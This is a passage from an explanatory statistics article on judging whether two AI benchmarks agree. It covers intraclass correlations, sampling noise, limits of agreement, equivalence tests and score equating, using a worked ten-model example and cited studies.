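| ICC(1,1) | ICC(1) | Benchmarks and residual, not separated | 0.916 |
| ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | Benchmarks and residual | 0.919 |
| ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | Residual only | 0.991 |

The first form is for studies in which each subject has a different set of raters, so it does not suit a comparison in which every model takes both tests.

The original scheme paired random raters with agreement and fixed raters with consistency. McGraw and Wong separated the two choices, so the laboratory can treat the benchmarks as fixed and still measure absolute agreement, as it needs to.

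Koo and Li turned the scheme into four questions for clinical researchers. Do the same raters rate every subject? Are the raters a random sample or the only ones of interest? Will the user rely on one rating or an average? Is the aim to measure agreement or consistency? Koo and Li also point out that the random and fixed versions give the same number, so the second question affects only how to interpret it. A report should state all four answers, along with the software and the 95% interval.

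Liljequist and colleagues see no need to choose a statistical model in advance. They would calculate all three single-score forms and compare them. If the values are within a few percent of each other, bias is probably negligible. In their worked example, muscle recordings from ten people on three days, the values are 0.706, 0.708 and 0.720, and the test for bias is not significant. If ICC(3,1) is clearly higher than ICC(2,1), bias is present, ICC(1,1) no longer estimates anything useful, and the analyst should report the other two. For the ten models, these are an ICC(2,1) of 0.919 and an ICC(3,1) of 0.991.

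Contrary to common practice, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark argue in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, published online in 2022, that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed. The raters in a study are rarely all the raters there could be, and few studies have the resources for every possible rater to assess every subject. Their third reason, the most interesting one for benchmarks, is that an intraclass correlation generalizes from a sample of raters to a population, so it is unclear what the generalization means if the sample is the population.

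Treating benchmarks as random effects makes sense when the goal is to generalize to other benchmarks. A laboratory choosing between A and B doesn't have that goal, so I think the limits of agreement suit it better, because they describe the two columns of numbers directly and an intraclass correlation describes them only indirectly. The coefficient is more useful to someone with five or six similar benchmarks who wants to know how much the choice among them matters.

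Either way, ten Hove and colleagues recommend using at least three raters for an accurate estimate and reporting every variance, so that readers can calculate the coefficient that suits their purpose. They also suggest that, when absolute scores matter, the standard error of measurement may be more informative than a coefficient of agreement. In the example, this error is √(17.8 + 2), or 4.4 points, for a single score. The difference between two scores has twice the variance, so a typical difference is 6.3 points, which matches the figure from the CCC and exceeds the tolerance of 5.

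If every model on a leaderboard has taken the same benchmarks, a constant gap between benchmarks can't affect the ranking, so consistency is the right standard for it. When different models have taken different benchmarks, part of the benchmark variance becomes error in the ranking, and the less their benchmarks overlap, the larger that part is. If Model 7 has only an A score and Model 8 only a B score, all of the benchmark variance counts as error, and the consistency coefficient falls to the level of the agreement coefficient.

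### Koo and Li's verbal scale

Koo and Li say that no standard values exist for acceptable reliability, but they offer a rule of thumb that researchers now cite widely:

| ICC | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | Poor |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | Moderate |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | Good |
| Above 0.90 | Excellent |

The ICC(2,1) of 0.919 in the ten-model example is excellent on this scale, but the CCC of 0.918 from the same scores is only moderate on McBride's. The two coefficients differ by less than 0.001, so the ratings differ only because the scales label similar values differently.

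Koo and Li suggest at least 30 varied subjects and at least three raters, and they apply the labels to the 95% interval instead of the estimate. Users often skip these conditions. The example has only ten models and two benchmarks, so it meets neither minimum, and its random-benchmark interval runs from poor to excellent.

Liljequist and colleagues prefer to convert a coefficient into the size of the errors. Without bias, an ICC of 0.8 means that the noise has half the standard deviation of the true scores. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the example, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 7.5 points. With an ICC of 0.9, it is still 5 points. Neither ICC is high enough for a laboratory that tolerates a difference of at most 5 points between two scores.

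### Both forms together: judging mental-health advice

In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could replace people with psychiatric training as judges of replies to patients. Three experts and four language models rated replies in 1,000 conversations on seven qualities, from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged each replying model's ratings over the conversations, left out judges' ratings of their own replies, and compared each judge with the experts across nine sets of replies. They reported both forms of the coefficient, and the bias, which here is the judge's average minus the experts'. Five of their 28 comparisons show the range:

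| Judge and quality | Bias | ICC(3,1) | ICC(2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, informativeness | −0.10 | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, understanding | +0.03 | 0.791 | 0.806 |
| GPT-4o, guidance | +0.77 | 0.849 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4o, empathy | +0.82 | 0.835 | 0.288 |
| o4-mini, safety | +0.25 | 0.259 | 0.117 |

GPT-4o's ratings of empathy show why both the consistency and agreement forms of the ICC are needed. Consistency was good at 0.835, but agreement was only 0.288 because GPT-4o rated empathy 0.82 points higher than the experts did. The experts' averages for the nine language models ranged only from 3.62 to 4.60, so the bias was almost as large as the gap between the best and worst models. On safety, o4-mini had a smaller bias, but both its consistency and agreement were poor, so adjusting its ratings by a constant would not produce good agreement.

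For Claude's ratings of understanding, agreement, ICC(2,1), is slightly higher than consistency, ICC(3,1), even though ICC(2,1) counts an extra source of error. This happens when the observed bias is smaller than chance alone would usually produce, which makes the estimate of V_B negative. When Liljequist and colleagues simulated data without bias, ICC(3,1) was the larger of the two in fewer than four runs out of ten.

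Badawi and colleagues resampled the nine sets of replies to get intervals. The interval for GPT-4o's consistency on empathy runs from 0.331 to 0.891, which spans poor to good on Koo and Li's scale. They also gave each comparison a status based only on the width of its interval, and GPT-4o's ratings of guidance received "good reliability". A clinic that relied on that status would be using a judge that scores guidance more than three quarters of a point too high on a five-point scale. They do advise reading the status together with agreement and bias, and they suggest calibration where the bias is steady.

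### Different forms for people and models: grading exams

The study of Linux exams mentioned earlier, *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, used a different coefficient for each kind of grader. Three instructors independently marked 1,200 answers, and their ICC(2,1) was 0.949, with an interval from 0.941 to 0.955. Four language models then marked the same answers, with and without the instructors' marking guide, and the researchers calculated ICC(3,1) between each model and the instructors' consensus. The values ranged from 0.779 for GPT 5.2 without the guide to 0.888 for Gemini 3.0 Pro with it.

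They reasoned that another instructor could replace any of the three, so the instructors are a sample, whereas the four models are the specific systems under test. They added that a constant offset in a model's marks is easy to correct, unlike a wrong ordering of students.

The first part of this argument supports treating the models as fixed, but not measuring consistency instead of agreement, because a fixed grader can still be too harsh and could wrongly fail students near the pass mark. The second part supports measuring consistency only if the university applies the correction. Without the guide, GLM 5 marked answers an average of 0.093 points too low, on questions worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points. Its ICC(3,1) was 0.793, and would have been the same if the offset had been ten times as large.

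Using two forms also makes the comparison between people and models slightly unfair, because differences in severity lower the instructors' 0.949 but not the models' figures. This hardly matters for Gemini with the guide, whose bias was only −0.014 points. For a harsher model, the university would also want ICC(2,1) against the consensus, or simply the bias and limits of agreement in exam points.

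## How much disagreement is only sampling noise

Limits of agreement, the CCC and ICC(2,1) count every difference between two scores as disagreement, including differences due to luck. A model may score higher on A than on B because A happens to contain more questions that suit it, or because it guessed well in that run. This is sampling noise, the variation that comes from the finite set of questions, votes or runs behind a score. If A's developers wrote a second test to the same specification, models would not get exactly the same scores on it as on A, and we should not expect B to match A more closely than that second test would.

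### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary population of questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√[p(1 − p)/n]

For a model that gets 60% of 2,000 questions correct, the standard error of the score is √(0.6 × 0.4/2000) = 0.0110, or 1.10 points. If A and B each have 2,000 questions and share none, their noise variances add, so the difference between a model's two scores has a standard deviation of √(1.10² + 1.10²) = 1.55 points from noise alone.

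In the ten-model example, the differences have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so their variance is 4. Noise accounts for 2.4 of this. The remaining 1.6 suggests real disagreement with a standard deviation of about 1.26 points, but it could also be due to chance. If noise were the only source of scatter, the sum of squared deviations divided by the noise variance, 36/2.4 = 15, would follow a chi-square distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. A value at least that large would occur about 9% of the time, so by this test the ten models do not clearly show any disagreement beyond the 6-point bias.

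However, the calculation assumes that sampling errors are independent across models, although all ten models answer the same questions. If A's questions happen to be easy, every model scores higher on A, which changes the bias but not the scatter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of similarly scoring models on many benchmarks. The difference between two models' scores usually had about the same variance as one model's score, which is half the variance expected if the two models had answered separate sets of questions. About half of the noise variance in each score was therefore common to both models.

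If that held for all ten models, noise would contribute only 1.2 to the variance of the differences. The real disagreement would then have a standard deviation of 1.67 points, and chi-square would be 30, which chance produces less than once in a thousand times. The ten models have widely spaced scores, and their sampling errors are probably less correlated than those of Wang's pairs, so the answer lies between the two calculations. It can be determined from results for individual questions, but not from published totals.

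On short tests, sampling noise alone can exceed the tolerance. GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions. At 60% correct, two tests of that length would have limits of agreement of about ±9.65 points from noise alone. A laboratory with a tolerance of 5 points would have to reject even a fresh copy of A, along with B. Each test would need about 740 questions to bring these limits within 5 points.

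The formula underestimates the standard error when questions come in related groups. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten languages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. For DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

Marking can add errors that asking more questions will not reduce. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models judge answers from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall severity made up 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average, and their disagreements about particular answers made up another 16.7%. The judge's severity is a fixed part of B if B always uses the same judge, but if the judge changes between versions, the error calculated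 from the number of questions is only a lower limit on the total error.

### Noise from runs and noise from questions

A language model can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Averaging several runs of the benchmark reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Variation between runs on the same question then contributes two thirds of the variance, and the choice of questions contributes one third. Averaging two runs cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

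The share due to questions can be much larger. *L2-Bench* (2026) ran each of 1,000 language-teaching tasks three times. Differences between tasks still made up 85–92% of the variance in a model's overall score, so measuring noise only by rerunning the tasks would have missed most of it.

Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, can make repeated runs agree more without reducing the total noise. At a temperature of zero, repeated runs mostly give the same answers, but in Miller's example the variance due to the choice of questions triples, which brings the total back to that of a single run at the normal temperature. Wang saw a similar shift on CRUXEval, a programming test. Most of the noise came from the questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from the runs at 0.8, but the total was about the same.

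Which noise matters depends on how the laboratory will use B. The US standards institute NIST distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in its *New Report*, which summarizes its 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If the laboratory always uses the same B questions, a model that happens to suit them keeps its advantage in every run, and only noise between runs will change its score. If B's developers replace the questions every month, noise from the choice of questions matters too.

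### Three ways to measure the noise

In their 1986 paper, Bland and Altman recommended measuring each subject twice with each method, because poor repeatability limits how well two methods can agree. Their 17 volunteers blew twice into each peak flow meter. The differences between repeated readings had a standard deviation of 21.6 litres a minute on the large meter and 28.2 on the mini meter. Doubling these figures gives repeatability coefficients of 43.2 and 56.4. About 95% of the differences between repeats should be no larger than the coefficient for that meter.

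The repeats also show how much of the disagreement between the meters was noise. The difference between two readings on the same meter contains the error of both, so a single reading has half the variance of that difference. The repeat differences had standard deviations of 21.6 for the large meter and 28.2 for the mini meter, so the expected noise variance for large minus mini is (21.6² + 28.2²)/2 = 631, a standard deviation of 25. The observed standard deviation was 38.8, so noise explains only about 42% of the variance. Even that estimate depends heavily on one volunteer, who blew 364 and then 460 into the mini meter. Without that pair, the mini meter's standard deviation falls from 28.2 to 16.3.

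A full repeat of a benchmark needs new questions as well as a new run. Rerunning the same questions measures only the noise between runs. Analysts often estimate that noise inefficiently, from the standard deviation of a few total scores. Wang recommends calculating the variance between runs for each question, then averaging over the questions. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance estimate from total scores was about 500 times as variable as the estimate from individual questions.

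Averaging repeated runs before comparing A with B makes the limits too narrow for single runs. Bland and Altman found a standard deviation of 33.2 between the meters when they averaged each volunteer's two readings. To restore the missing error, they used

√(s_D² + s₁²/4 + s₂²/4)

where s_D is the standard deviation of the differences between averages, and s₁ and s₂ are those of the differences between repeats on each meter. The result was 37.7, close to the 38.8 from single readings. A laboratory that averages several runs in the comparison but will score future models on one run needs the same kind of correction.

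When there is no second set of questions, the analyst can split the existing one. *Split-half reliability* is the correlation between the models' scores on two random halves, averaged over many splits. Each half is noisier than the full test, so the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the correlation r to full length:

reliability = 2r/(1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.90, the full test has a reliability of 0.947. The highest correlation we can expect between A and B is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If B had no noise, this maximum would be the square root of A's reliability.

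In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), two random halves of the human respondents correlated at only 0.35 on one measure, but a language model's predictions correlated at 0.47 with a half. The predictions had no sampling noise of their own, so their ceiling was √0.35, or 0.59, rather than 0.35. Similarly, a very long benchmark can agree with a short one better than the short one agrees with a second version of itself.

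The third method is the bootstrap, this time resampling questions instead of families of models. Each draw takes 2,000 questions from A and 2,000 from B with replacement, uses the same questions for all ten models, and recalculates the scores and the variance of their differences. Over thousands of draws, this variance averages more than the original 4 because resampling adds sampling noise a second time. The increase estimates the noise in the original variance. It accounts for luck that the models share, so it would show whether 2.4 or 1.2 was nearer the truth. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for the standard error of one score, but not for more complicated statistics, and the CCC is one of those.

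### Two calculations of the ceiling for rankings

*STRABLE* (2026) calculates how well two independent benchmarks of the same size would agree on a ranking. It tests 445 machine-learning pipelines on 108 tables of data and treats the tables as a random sample from a population. Suppose two pipelines' expected scores differ by Δ, and each pipeline's score on a single table varies around its expected value with standard deviation σ. The expected Kendall's tau between two benchmarks of N tables each is then the average, over all pairs of pipelines, of

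erf²(Δ√N / 2σ)

where erf, the error function, rises from 0 for tied pipelines towards 1 for well-separated ones. Without the square, it is the probability that one benchmark orders the pair correctly minus the probability that it does not. The square appears because both benchmarks are subject to luck. For example, if Δ is a fifth of σ and N is 54, one benchmark orders the pair correctly 85% of the time, but two benchmarks give the same order only 75% of the time.

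The researchers measured tau between non-overlapping subsets of the tables. With 54 tables in each subset, it averaged about 0.86. Extending the fitted curve to 108 tables gave about 0.90 between two full-sized benchmarks, and 0.93 between one of them and the ranking from an unlimited supply of tables. The simplest version of the formula assumes that deviations are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread for every pipeline. An extension allows for the fact that some pipelines suit certain kinds of table, but the figures for 108 tables are still extrapolations.

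A ceiling makes low values of tau easier to interpret. The ranking from the six food tables had a tau of only 0.27 with the full ranking. Random sets of six tables nearly always had a higher tau, so food tables probably favour different pipelines. The education tables had a tau of 0.54, which was only borderline for a set of their size, so it isn't clear evidence of disagreement.

Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, estimate the ceiling by subsampling instead. Their tool searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for questions relevant to a stated use, such as solving puzzles. They ranked eight models on the questions it found and on an established test for the same use. Because the tool found few questions, they drew 50 random subsets of the same size from the established test and used the average tau between each subset's ranking and the full test's as the ceiling.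 From this ceiling they subtracted the tau between the found questions and equally small subsets of the established test. They interpreted a large difference as evidence that the found questions and the established test measure different things.

This ceiling is somewhat too high because each subset's questions are also in the full test, and the full test has less noise than a subset. The comparison with the found questions is between two small samples, so the remainder would usually be positive even if both measured the same ability. In *STRABLE*, tau for a benchmark of 54 tables is about 0.90 against an unlimited benchmark but 0.86 against another benchmark of 54, which suggests the size of the error. Comparing two separate subsets of the established test would give a fairer ceiling, and Diddee and colleagues report subsets of equal size as a check. Their most striking results are too large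 for this flaw to explain. For example, on questions about Hinduism, the best models on one benchmark could fall almost to last place on another.

### How noise lowers r, the CCC and ICC(2,1)

Noise adds to the variance of each set of scores but, if it is independent, not to their covariance. It therefore enlarges the denominator of all three coefficients and leaves the numerator alone. If two benchmarks have equal noise and no real disagreement, each coefficient has an expected value of roughly

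variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + noise variance)

At 60% correct, this gives the following ceilings:

| Standard deviation of true scores | 198 questions each | 2,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 points | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 2 points | 0.25 | 0.77 |

An r of 0.67 between two short tests could thus mean serious disagreement if the models vary widely, or none if they are similar.

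Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without noise by dividing the observed r by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For the CCC and ICC(2,1), the analyst can subtract the noise variance from the denominator. In the ten-model example, with a noise variance of 1.2 in each score, these corrections raise r from 0.991 to 0.997, the CCC from 0.918 to 0.923 and ICC(2,1) from 0.919 to 0.924. The CCC and ICC(2,1) stay near 0.92 because the correction doesn't remove the bias.

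Larger corrections for noise are unreliable. In an illustration from *Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology*, noise reduced a true correlation of 0.7 to an observed 0.41 among 200 people. Correcting the observed value means dividing by reliabilities that are themselves uncertain. When *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulated realistic data with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

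The correction is more useful for checking whether noise could explain a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant text in a prompt changed different models' answers to each question, and found that these changes were almost uncorrelated between models. Noise alone could not have produced values near zero on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, because it would have reduced a true correlation of 0.30 to no less than about 0.22.

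A corrected coefficient near 1 suggests that the benchmarks would rank models similarly without sampling noise, and that longer versions would agree better, but it does not make the current versions interchangeable. The laboratory will release or reject a model based on its actual score, which includes noise, so it should compare the uncorrected limits of agreement with its tolerance. Adding questions may help if B fails mainly because of noise, but not if the benchmarks really disagree.

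*Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures data* describes the coefficient of individual agreement, which compares the disagreement between two methods with the disagreement between repeats of the same method. One version divides the average squared difference between repeats by the average squared difference between methods. For the ten models, this is 2.4/39.6, or 0.06. The bias between the benchmarks makes it this low, and after a 6-point correction it would be about 0.6. But a high value shows only that changing benchmarks adds little to the existing noise. Two very short tests could have a coefficient close to 1 and still differ by 10 points on the same model.

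### When benchmarks share questions

Developers often build a cheaper benchmark by selecting questions from a larger one, or draw two benchmarks from the same public collection. A lucky answer to a shared question raises both scores, so its effect cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. The benchmarks therefore agree more closely than they would on new questions.

Suppose A and B each have 2,000 questions and share half of them. If the analyst reuses each model's answers to the shared questions, the noise in the difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 1.10 points, instead of the 1.55 expected with no shared questions. The standard deviation is also 1.10 if B is a random half of A, but it would be 1.90 if B were a separate test of 1,000 questions. Miller and Wang both recommend shared questions for comparing two models, because cancelling the shared noise makes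 a real difference between the models easier to see. In a comparison of two benchmarks, the same cancellation hides noise that will return when either developer replaces the questions.

Spearman's correction makes this worse because it assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that correlated errors can raise a correlation instead of lowering it. The correction then divides the inflated r by a number below 1, which inflates it further.

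The analyst should remove the shared questions from one benchmark and rescore it before calculating anything. If B is a subset of A, the comparison is then between B and the questions in A that B leaves out. Scores on this smaller version of A are noisier, so the limits will be wider than for the full test, by an amount that the standard error formula gives roughly. Exact duplicates are easy to find, but reworded questions, translations and questions about the same passage can also correlate the two scores' sampling errors. If the laboratory will keep both sets of questions unchanged, it can include the shared ones because the agreement on them is real, but the result then applies only to those two sets.

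## Reaching a verdict, and converting scores when the benchmarks fail

The laboratory's verdict on B depends on the uncorrected limits of agreement and on how precisely the sample estimates them. The CCC and ICC(2,1) can summarize the result for readers, but the verdict doesn't depend on them.

### A decision procedure

1. Fix the tolerance, the models and the scoring rules before looking at any scores.
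2. Draw the difference plot. If the differences rise, fall or fan out with the score, use limits that vary with the score and judge each part of the scale separately.
3. Calculate both limits of agreement and their exact 95% confidence intervals.
4. Accept B if both intervals lie entirely within the tolerance. Reject it if either interval lies entirely outside. Otherwise the question is still open, and the laboratory needs more models.
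5. Report the CCC or ICC(2,1) with its interval, along with the means and standard deviations of the scores.

MedCalc credits the acceptance rule to a 2004 paper by Stöckl and colleagues. In the ten-model example, the interval for the upper limit starts at 8.3, above the tolerance of 5, so the laboratory should reject B.

Bland and Altman reasoned similarly about the peak flow meters. They suggested that a difference of 10 litres a minute would be harmless, while one of 100 would probably rule out the mini meter. The confidence intervals for the two limits ran from −114 to −45 and from 41 to 110. Even if the true limits were the narrowest of these, −45 and 41, the meters could differ by more than 40 litres a minute.

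A looser rule compares the limits with the tolerance and ignores their intervals. A 2026 medical review, *Correlation between central venous oxygen saturation and mixed venous oxygen saturation*, defined its two measurements as interchangeable if the limits of agreement and the 95% interval for the bias all lay within ±5%. With hundreds of patients, the looser and stricter rules nearly coincide, but with ten models they can lead to different verdicts.

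### Why verbal scales cannot decide

The agreement in the ten-model example is "moderate" on McBride's scale but "excellent" on Koo and Li's. Neither scale takes the laboratory's tolerance into account, so choosing between the labels would not help.

Suppose every score in the example were a third as large. The scores on A would run from about 13 to 28, and the bias would be 2 points. The confidence intervals for the limits would extend from −0.5 to 4.5, so the laboratory would accept B. But the CCC and ICC(2,1) would not change, because dividing every score by 3 divides the numerator and the denominator of each coefficient by 9. The labels "moderate" and "excellent" would therefore apply both to the original pair of benchmarks, which fails the test, and to the rescaled pair, which passes it.

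### Testing whether the bias is small enough

A nonsignificant bias proves little, as the peak flow meter example showed. Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof of an ordinary significance test. It assumes that the bias is at least as large as the tolerance, and the analyst needs evidence to reject that assumption.

The usual method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. One test checks whether the bias is above −5, the other whether it is below 5, and the benchmarks pass only if both results are significant at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the bias lies within the tolerance. In the ten-model example that interval is

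6 ± 1.83 × 0.63, or 4.8 to 7.2

so B fails this test too.

Passing would not have been enough, because large differences in opposite directions cancel out when the bias is calculated. If ten models score 10 points higher on A and another ten score 10 points higher on B, the 90% interval for the bias runs from −4.0 to 4.0. The benchmarks then pass with a tolerance of 5, even though the limits of agreement are about ±20.

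Shieh (2022), in *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs*, describes the same problem with medicines. Two versions of a drug can have the same average effect even if many patients respond differently to them, so equivalent means don't show that a patient can safely switch. Researchers proposed individual equivalence to address this. It requires a stated share of the differences, such as the central 95%, to lie within an acceptable range. Comparing limits of agreement with a tolerance is a similar test.

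An equivalence test of the bias is enough when only averages matter. For example, a research group that tracks the mean score of all new models each year could switch benchmarks if the bias were small, provided it did not interpret individual scores.

### Patterns of results

The statistics are more informative together than separately, because they show why a pair of benchmarks failed.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
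|---|---|---|
| Intervals for both limits inside the tolerance | Close agreement | Replace A with B for similar models |
| Intervals for the limits cross the tolerance | Too few models | Run more models |
| Limits too far from zero but close together; ICC(3,1) well above ICC(2,1) | Constant shift | Try subtracting the bias |
| High r, with a slope on the difference plot that noise can't explain | Proportional bias | Try a linear conversion |
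| Bias near zero, limits far apart | Scatter between models | Check for noise and add questions if that is the cause; otherwise keep A |
| Limits outside the tolerance, high CCC and ICC(2,1) | Models that vary widely | Reject B despite the coefficients |
| Intervals for both limits inside the tolerance, low CCC and ICC(2,1) | Models that are very similar | Accept B despite the coefficients |

The ten-model example fits both the constant-shift row and the row with high coefficients. Bias accounts for most of the disagreement, so B might still be useful after a correction.

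### Subtracting a constant

Bland and Altman wrote in 1986 that one can adjust for a consistent bias by subtracting it from the new method's scores. Here the laboratory adds 6 to every B score, and this leaves the standard deviation of the differences at 2.

For a new model, the 95% prediction interval must allow for error in the estimated correction as well as for scatter:

±2.26 × 2 × √(1 + 1/10) = ±4.7

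This is just inside the tolerance of 5. If the next model scores 60 on B, the laboratory can expect it to score between about 61 and 71 on A.

The limits of agreement are now −3.9 and 3.9, also inside the tolerance. But the confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 7.6 for the upper limit and from −7.6 to −2.3 for the lower. Both intervals extend from inside the tolerance to outside it, so the corrected B is neither accepted nor rejected. The prediction interval is narrower because it concerns one new model, averaged over the uncertainty in the sample, while the confidence intervals concern the limits for all future models, which could be much wider than the estimates.

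Requiring both confidence intervals to fit inside the tolerance is cautious. Shieh shows that such rules wrongly accept less often than their nominal error rate, so they also reject more good replacements than necessary. He derives an exact test that is easier to pass. Adapting his reasoning to ten paired differences lowers the required tolerance from 7.6 points to just under 6, but the corrected B would still fail.

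Testing more models could resolve the question. If the standard deviation stayed at 2 and the remaining bias stayed at zero, about 55 models would bring the outer ends of the intervals within 5 points. A laboratory planning a study should run more than that, because the standard deviation in a new sample could easily exceed 2. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Size for Assessing Agreement between Two Methods of Measurement*, base their planning method on comparing confidence intervals with a preset limit in this way. A rough calculation suggests that an 80% chance of acceptance would require about 125 models.

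The correction also creates an error that all converted scores share. If the true bias is 7, adding 6 leaves converted scores one point too low on average, and converting more models won't cancel the error. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010), in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, give the same warning about school and college tests, where a mistake in the conversion can affect everyone who takes them. An equivalence test on the original ten models can't detect an error in the correction, because the correction has already made their mean difference exactly zero.

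### Linear conversion

A constant can't correct proportional bias. The earlier example of B = 0.8A + 10 with added scatter had B scores of 44, 44, 51, 53, 58, 65, 63, 70, 76 and 76, for the same ten A scores. Regressing A on B gives

predicted A = 1.246B − 12.3

so a model with 70 on B should score about 75 on A.

In their 2003 paper, Bland and Altman advised judging the 95% prediction interval from such a regression the same way as limits of agreement. In their simulated data, the interval extended an average of 2.85 either side of the prediction, almost the same as the limits of −2.92 and 2.80. In the benchmark example, it extends 6.4 points either side in the middle of the scale and 7.0 at the ends. The converted B therefore fails with a tolerance of 5, even though the regression line has removed the trend. It fails partly because multiplying B by 1.246 also enlarges its random errors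 by about a quarter.

Testing the line on the ten models used to fit it understates its error. The root-mean-square error for those models is 2.4 points, but it rises to 3.0 if the analyst leaves out each model in turn, fits the line to the other nine and predicts the missing score. More flexible conversions can be far more misleading. In the original ten-model example, a polynomial with ten coefficients would reproduce all ten A scores exactly, but could give absurd results for a B score that falls between those of two models.

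Leaving out one model at a time is a useful first check, but the omitted model often has close relatives among the other nine. Leaving out a whole family is a harder test and closer to what happens when a new developer appears. The final check should use models that were not used to fit the conversion or to choose between a constant, a line and a curve. The laboratory freezes the formula, runs the new models on both benchmarks, and applies the decision procedure to A minus converted B.

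### What equating requires beyond a good fit

A regression line that predicts A from B cannot be reversed to predict B from A. In the same data, the line that predicts B from A has a slope of 0.781, which inverts to 1.281 points of A for each point of B, compared with 1.246 from the first line. Holland notes that statisticians have known about this asymmetry since Galton's work in the nineteenth century. Each regression pulls its predictions towards the mean, so a score converted from A to B and back ends up closer to the mean. Here an A score of 85 would return as 84.4. With the same means and a correlation of 0.80, it would return as 77.

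Linear equating avoids this by matching the means and standard deviations of the two sets of scores:

converted A = ā + (s_a/s_b)(B − b̄)

In the example, this conversion is 1.263B − 13.3, and its inverse converts A back into B exactly. But when predicting a given model's score, it has a slightly larger average error than regression.

Being reversible is only one of five traditional requirements for equating, which Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, examined:

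- Both tests measure the same ability.
- Both tests are equally reliable.
- The conversion from B to A is the exact inverse of the one from A to B.
- It makes no difference to a test-taker which test they take.
- The conversion is the same in every population.

Reliability matters even when the average conversion is perfect. Suppose a model would score 57 on an unlimited supply of A questions, so it should fail at the laboratory's pass mark of 60. It would pass by luck about 0.3% of the time on a 2,000-question version of A, but about 27% of the time on an equally difficult 100-question version. A developer whose model falls slightly short would much prefer the shorter test, so the two versions are not interchangeable.

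Dorans and Holland concentrated on the last requirement, that an equating function should not depend on the group of people who supplied the data. If the tests are not equatable, different groups may need different conversions. Dorans and Holland proposed two root-mean-square measures of how far the conversions for subgroups differ. A laboratory can do something similar by fitting the conversion separately to large and small models, or to different developers' models, and checking whether the conversions differ by more than its tolerance. In the ten-model example, the constant correction passes this check. When B = 0.8A + 10 exactly, the constant correction fails because weaker and stronger models need different constants, but the linear conversion passes.

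Even good software can't make two different tests equatable. *Module 10 Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025), a teaching module from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, warns that equating methods were designed for minor differences in difficulty between forms of the same test. Item response theory models the chance of success on a question from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The module adds that many practitioners wrongly expect it to work for tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability. Most pairs of AI benchmarks differ in at least one of these ways.

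### Epoch's common scale

A common scale can still be useful for other purposes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The work came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with co-authors at Google DeepMind. Each model gets one capability value, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

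score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The method fits all the values together by minimizing the squared errors plus a small penalty on extreme values. Two models can be compared without having taken the same benchmark, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks they did take.

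The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every C and D, or if you multiply every C and D by a constant and divide every slope by it. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch's Capabilities Index uses the same approach with different units.

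The curve also gives a conversion between any two benchmarks. Suppose, with invented values, that A has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2, while B has a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 3. A score of 60% on A implies a capability of about 1.20, which in turn implies a score of 29% on B. The two scores correspond to the same capability but are 31 points apart, so a raw score on one benchmark cannot replace a raw score on the other.

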